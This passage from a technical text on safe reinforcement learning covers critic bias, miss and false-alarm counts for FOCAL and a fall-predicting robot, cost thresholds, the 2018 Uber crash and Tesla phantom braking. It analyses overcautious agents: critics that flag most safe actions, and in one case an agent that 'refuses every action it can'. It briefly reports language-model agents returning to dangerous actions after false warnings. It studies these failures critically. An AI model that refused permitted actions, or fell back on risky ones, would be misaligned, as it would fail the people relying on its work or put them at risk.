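A policy's cost relative to the limit is another sign of whether k is set well. A policy that keeps breaking the limit may need a higher k, but one that stays far below it is not necessarily too cautious. In Guo and colleagues' results, the HalfCheetah policy had a cost of 0 and still earned most of the available reward. In COX-Q's running tests, the other methods had almost no cost on the humanoid robot because their policies never learned to walk fast enough to break the speed limit.

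Changing k in simulation helps settle such cases. The old value was too high if a lower k increases the reward and the cost stays within the limit, and too low if a higher k reduces violations with little loss of reward. If a higher k only reduces the reward, the remaining violations probably come from errors that the critics share. The designer can confirm this by checking the predictions just before each violation. If all the critics predicted a low cost and their standard deviation was near zero, no value of k will help, and the agent needs better data or more varied critics.

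The best value of k also depends on the rest of the training setup. CAL normally makes 20 updates for each new step of experience. Li and Kooij found that this quickly made CAL too cautious on their tasks, where the cost was either 0 or 1, so they reduced the number to one. A designer who changes the number of updates, the cost signal or the dataset should therefore test k again.

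## Counting both errors and weighing their consequences

Raising a critic's estimates usually reduces missed catastrophes but adds phantom ones. To judge whether the change was worthwhile, a designer has to count both kinds of error and compare the harm they do. Most of the experiments described so far report only total cost and reward, which can look acceptable even when the critic makes many errors of both kinds.

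### From error rates to counts

Keswani and colleagues measured both errors for FOCAL, their method for learning a safe policy from fixed data. On the three tasks where violations occurred, the hazard critic classified between 12.5% and 25.7% of unsafe steps as safe. Across all five tasks, it labeled between 9.2% and 32.4% of safe steps as unsafe.

The two ranges overlap, but safe steps were far more common, so the counts differ much more than the rates. Keswani and colleagues do not report how many steps were unsafe. The number follows from the precision P, which is the share of passed steps that were in fact safe. Let u be the share of all steps that are unsafe, m the share of unsafe steps that the critic passes, and f the share of safe steps that it flags. Then:

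u / (1 − u) = (1 − f) × (1 − P) / (m × P)

For the drone task DroneRun, this gives the 13.5% of unsafe steps mentioned earlier. The percentages in the table are published figures, and the counts come from this arithmetic.

| Task | Steps | Unsafe steps | Unsafe steps passed | Safe steps flagged | Flagged for each one passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 4,000 | 540 | 140 (25.7%) | 1,120 (32.4%) | 8 |
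| CarCircle | 6,000 | 970 | 120 (12.5%) | 1,100 (21.9%) | 9 |
| AntCircle | 9,333 | 2,460 | 540 (22.1%) | 2,150 (31.2%) | 4 |
| AntVelocity | 20,000 | 0 | undefined | 1,840 (9.2%) | undefined |
| SwimmerVelocity | 20,000 | 0 | undefined | 4,060 (20.3%) | undefined |

The ratio in the last column equals (f / m) × (1 − u) / u, so it depends on the base rate as well as on the critic. With DroneRun's error rates, misses and needless flags would be equally common only if 56% of steps were unsafe. At the toy world's base rate of 0.1%, the same error rates would produce about 3 misses and 3,240 needless flags in 10,000 steps.

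But a critic trained where disasters are that rare would have different error rates. If it learned from logs of cautious behavior and predicted zero cost everywhere, it would miss all ten disasters and raise no false alarms.

### Limits of the FOCAL counts

Because steps are labeled in hindsight, one late violation makes every earlier step of its episode unsafe too. If the 4,000 DroneRun steps come from the usual 20 test episodes, each episode lasts 200 steps, and as few as three episodes could account for all 540 unsafe steps. The 25.7% miss rate may therefore be based on very few separate events.

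Outcomes also provide different evidence about the two errors. The critic should flag an action only if even the best later actions cannot prevent a violation. A violation after an unflagged step therefore does not prove the critic wrong, because the policy may have missed a chance to avoid it. A safe ending does prove that a safe continuation existed, so in a deterministic simulator, every flag on a step that led to one was wrong. If outcomes involve chance, the agent may only have been lucky, and the flag may have been a false alarm rather than a phantom.

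FOCAL's critic is biased towards caution by design. It takes the higher of two predicted scores and flags an action when the result is above zero. It is trained on scores of −1 for a safe state and +25 for a violation, and training with squared error makes its prediction an average. If an action leads straight to a violation with probability p and to complete safety otherwise, the average is about −1 + 26p, which is positive once p exceeds about 4%.

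The critic had also filtered the candidate actions, so FOCAL carried out a flagged action only when the critic had flagged all 16. On DroneRun this happened on about 38% of steps. The drone kept flying and matched the best reward of any method that stayed within the cost limit. If each flag had triggered an emergency stop, the same error rate would have ruined the task.

Finally, the training data contained many violations. In the datasets for three of the running robots, more than 97% of episodes had at least one. Keswani and colleagues retrained FOCAL for those robots on only the 20% of episodes with the lowest total cost. None of the three robots then incurred any cost in testing, but two earned much less reward.

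| Robot | Reward with all data | Reward with the lowest-cost 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Hopper | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.95 | 0.94 |

More phantom catastrophes could explain the lower rewards, but so could the choice of episodes. These robots incur a cost when they run too fast, so the lowest-cost episodes probably contain less of the fast running that earns reward, and FOCAL keeps its actions close to the recorded ones. The critic's error rates would help distinguish the two explanations, but Keswani and colleagues report them only for critics trained on the full data.

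The violations in the test were also much more frequent than rare disasters. The retained episodes had average costs between 10 and 19. If each violating step costs 1 and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, at least 1% of the steps were violations, ten times the toy world's base rate.

Training on a random quarter of the data raised the average cost on DroneCircle from zero to 53% of the limit and barely changed the reward. On AntRun, it lowered the reward from 0.34 to 0.26, and the cost stayed close to zero. Less data may have made the agent take too much risk on DroneCircle and be too cautious on AntRun, although each result averages only three training runs.

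### Fewer missed falls, more needless warnings

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* compares two predictors of falls by a simulated four-legged robot. The paper's own critic estimates whether the robot will stay upright over the next fraction of a second. The other predictor follows SafeFall, an earlier system for humanoid robots. The robot received random pushes on flat and uneven ground.

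A "false positive" in this paper is a miss, as noted earlier, so the table uses plain names for both errors.

| Measure | New critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | New critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed falls | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Needless warnings | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning time | 0.60 s | 0.24 s | 0.50 s | 0.34 s |

On flat ground, the new critic missed about half as many falls as SafeFall but gave four to five times as many needless warnings. Several design choices make it warn more readily. It averages the two most pessimistic of its five critics, and unsafe states make up 80% of each training batch. If only 1% of states were truly unsafe, a 50% danger prediction from a critic trained on such batches would correspond to a true probability of about 0.25%.

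The new critic had trained only on flat ground. On uneven ground, its share of missed falls more than doubled, while its share of needless warnings dropped slightly. This fits the earlier account of unfamiliar states, in which a critic tends to underestimate dangers absent from its training data.

The figures are more reliable for ranking the predictors than for measuring their errors. A predictor that misses 8% of unsafe episodes and wrongly flags 7.4% of safe ones must be right about more than 92% of episodes, but the paper reports an accuracy of 62%. The error rates also cover only the last five steps of each episode, a tenth of a second. This short window was meant to be fair to SafeFall, which predicts over a shorter horizon, but it excludes false alarms earlier in the episode, where a predictor with a longer horizon has more chances to raise them.

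If we take the rates at face value, the benefit of switching from SafeFall to the new critic depends on how often the robot falls. If half of 1,000 episodes on flat ground end in a fall, the switch avoids 44 misses and adds 29 needless warnings. If only 1% do, it avoids about 0.9 misses and adds 57 needless warnings, or roughly 65 for each miss avoided. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much harm each type of error causes.

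### When caution is worth its cost

Suppose an agent can take a precaution, such as braking or choosing a longer route. Let C be the cost of the precaution when no disaster was coming, and L the loss it avoids when one was, after subtracting the cost of the precaution itself. If the probability of disaster is p, the precaution saves pL on average and wastes (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when:

p > C / (C + L)

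If the two harms are equal, the agent should act when disaster is more likely than not. If L is 1,000 times C, it should act when the probability of disaster exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. In the example of the falling robot, where 1% of episodes end in a fall, the new critic is the better choice if a missed fall does more than about 65 times the harm of a needless warning.

FOCAL makes such a choice by scoring safety as −1 and a violation as +25. This gives a threshold of 1/26, the same as setting L to 25 times C. That threshold may suit a simulated robot that goes slightly over a speed limit, but for a machine that could kill someone, it would mean accepting a 3% chance of death to avoid a minor delay.

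Tail weighting lowers the threshold further. If the agent compares C with the CVaR at level α instead of the mean cost, a small probability of disaster counts 1/α times as much, so the threshold becomes α × C / (C + L). With α = 1% and L at 1,000 times C, the agent takes the precaution once the probability of disaster reaches about 0.001%. A designer who has already included the full harm of a disaster in L should have a separate reason for this extra factor of 100, such as wanting to avoid ruin even at a high average cost.

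### Needless caution with correct probabilities

Even if every probability is correct, about 999 of every 1,000 precautions taken right at a 0.1% threshold turn out to be unnecessary. The evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke-detector principle. People accept a smoke detector that reacts to burnt toast because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm. Nesse argues that natural selection shaped defences such as vomiting and anxiety in the same way, so they often respond when there is no real threat.

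A high share of needless warnings is weak evidence of phantom catastrophes. On DroneRun, about 74% of the steps that FOCAL's critic flagged were safe in hindsight. But a critic that flags actions at a 4% chance of violation could be wrong on 96% of its borderline flags without overestimating the risk.

We can test for phantoms by checking whether disasters follow warnings as often as the critic predicted. Suppose an agent could ignore 10,000 warnings, each with a predicted probability of 0.2%. If 20 disasters follow, the predictions were correct on average, even though the other 9,980 warnings were false alarms. If only two follow, the predictions were about ten times too high. With only 1,000 warnings, seeing no disasters would be weak evidence that the predictions were too high, because correct predictions would produce that result about 14% of the time.

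The test is harder when warnings depend on each other. On AntVelocity, FOCAL's critic flagged 1,840 steps and no violation occurred. If each flag referred to a separate danger with a 4% chance of happening, about 70 violations should have followed, so the flags would almost certainly include phantoms. But if all the flags in an episode referred to one shared danger, and the steps came from 20 episodes, there was a 46% chance of seeing no violation. We can't tell which case applies from the number of flagged steps alone.

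### Where the asymmetry weakens

Precautions often carry serious risks of their own, which weakens the case for frequent caution. Stopping or swerving, for example, can cause an accident. If hard braking has a 5% chance of causing a crash as bad as the one the driver fears, C is at least 5% of L, and the threshold rises from a tiny number to about 5%. In medicine or disaster relief, doing nothing as a precaution can directly cause deaths, and C may be as large as L.

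In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, a shield changes a robot's movements when a critic predicts danger. The critic worked best when it looked 25 steps (half a second) ahead. With 50 steps, the robot tended to complete fewer runs and earn less reward, especially under stronger pushes. The paper attributes this partly to overly conservative predictions, so some of the extra caution was apparently making the robot fall.

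In one recorded run of a variant with an inaccurate model of the robot's physics, the critic's safety rating for the predicted next state dropped to about 0.5, while its rating for the state the robot actually reached stayed close to 1. The shield had corrected the robot's movements to avoid a danger that did not exist.

People can also start ignoring frequent warnings or turn them off. Suppose one detector catches 99% of disasters but raises so many alarms that staff ignore half of them, while another catches 80% and staff respond every time. The first detector leads to action in about 50% of disasters and the second in 80%. False warnings similarly drove Gallego's language-model agents back to the dangerous actions.

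As L grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero and the agent starts to react to noise in the critic. Suppose the critic's estimates of the probability of disaster in harmless states have normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The table shows how many harmless states the agent then avoids.

| L as a multiple of C | Threshold | Harmless states avoided |
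|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | almost none |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 46% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 50% |

Many critics have an output layer that always gives disaster some positive probability. With such a critic, the last figure becomes 100%, and the agent refuses every action it can. If stopping also carries a tiny chance of an unlimited loss, acting and stopping both have an infinite expected cost, and the rule cannot rank them.

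Designers can set a finite L, or refuse to act on differences in probability smaller than the critic's known error. The second remedy ignores real dangers whose probability is below that error, so it makes sense only alongside a separate search for them.

### Suppressed braking in the Uber crash

Automated driving shows both errors and what can happen when a company reduces one without tracking the other. In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash.

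The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. She was a missed hazard until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the software first placed her fully in the car's path.

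Avoiding her now required an emergency manoeuvre. Uber had programmed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

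The delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car could no longer avoid her. The software then only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit her.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car was about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at once with the software's maximum force would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. But the software limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The software's failure to predict her path during the preceding four seconds therefore probably mattered more than the delay.

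The NTSB named a different probable cause: the operator had been looking at her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

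Uber delayed the car's response to every detected emergency in case it was a phantom, which held back correct warnings as much as false ones. Judged by the threshold, this could be reasonable only if the operator reliably caught the real emergencies. Uber made that less likely by not alerting the operator when the delay began. It had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car.

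After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable. It also made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving. Keeping the movement history improves the estimate itself, so it could reduce misses without adding phantoms.

### Phantom braking in Teslas

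Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a car slows suddenly with nothing in its way. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into phantom braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2022), lists 354 complaints, no crashes and an estimated 416,000 vehicles.

The phantom-braking events involved adaptive cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance features, not the separate emergency-braking system, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). Drivers reported losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speeds, but the cars stayed in their lanes and none stopped completely. Tesla released software updates in 2022 to reduce the problem.

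NHTSA closed its investigation into Tesla "phantom braking" on 29 June 2026, according to its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), which lists 1,182 complaint reports. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that the investigation covered nearly 695,000 vehicles by then, and that reported incidents had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026. NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard to drivers, and stated that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

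These figures suggest that C was fairly low for this kind of braking. They do not measure how often the braking happened, because many drivers never complain and others complain after reading about the problem. Complaints rose when Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, which could point to a technical cause, but they also rose after Tesla announced that year a recall over phantom braking.

The fall in complaints also can't show whether the updates improved Tesla's estimates or only made the cars less ready to brake. A less sensitive system would also reduce phantom braking, but it would miss more hazards. Drivers notice when a car brakes for nothing, but they may not notice that the software missed a hazard if they braked in time themselves. A regulator that relied on complaints would therefore learn about the drop in phantom braking long before it learned about the additional missed hazards.

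### Finding phantoms by sampling

Phantoms are hard to find in ordinary operating records because the agent avoids the states where they occur. A tester has to sample from the options the agent rejected. With FOCAL, for instance, a tester could save the simulator's state, pick some of the rejected candidate actions at random, and run each from that state to see whether a safe continuation exists.

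Checking a random sample of flagged options works well because phantoms tend to be common among them. If 74% of flags are needless, as on DroneRun, checking 100 at random would estimate that share to within about 9 percentage points. In a real car, developers can record the moments when the software would have braked hard, without letting it brake, and then look for an obstacle in the recording.

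Distinguishing phantoms from false alarms takes more work, especially when the predicted probability is low. If the critic predicts a 50% chance of disaster, five clean runs from the same state are good evidence against the prediction, since they would occur only 3% of the time if it were right. If the critic predicts 1%, the same standard requires about 350 clean runs. Spreading these runs over many states with similar predictions shows whether the critic overestimates the group's risk on average, but not which states are phantoms.

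Because some of the flagged dangers are real, these runs belong in a simulator.

### Finding missed hazards by deliberate search

Random sampling is a poor way to find missed catastrophes. With DroneRun's error rates and the toy world's base rate, only about one passed state in 2,600 would be a disaster. Even a tester who recognised every disaster they checked would need about 7,900 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one.

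A deliberate search changes the conditions to make failures more likely. The tester can look for situations where the real cost is high but the critic's prediction is low, for example by letting an optimiser choose the starting position, the weather or the timing of a push. Testing the walking robot on uneven ground was a simple version of this, and the miss rate was 17.6%, compared with 8.0% on flat ground.

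Knowing how the software works can direct the search. According to the NTSB, Uber's software did not assign a goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing only from their observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. This suggests testing with people who cross away from crosswalks while pushing or carrying something that makes them hard to classify. Ordinary test drives might include very few such people.

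The tester has to reweight failures found this way to estimate how often they would occur in normal use. If the search makes hard pushes 100 times as common as they are in normal use, each failure caused by a hard push should count as a hundredth of a failure. Without this correction, a designer could wrongly conclude from a successful search that the system is extremely dangerous, and make it needlessly cautious.

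A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would have found a hazard that was there. A tester can check this by planting known hazards in the simulator. Suppose the tester plants 20, and the search finds 15 of them along with six hazards that nobody knew about. A detection rate of 75% suggests that there were about eight unknown hazards, so about two remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the planted hazards are as hard to find as the unknown ones, and it will be too low if the tester planted only the kinds that people already think to look for.
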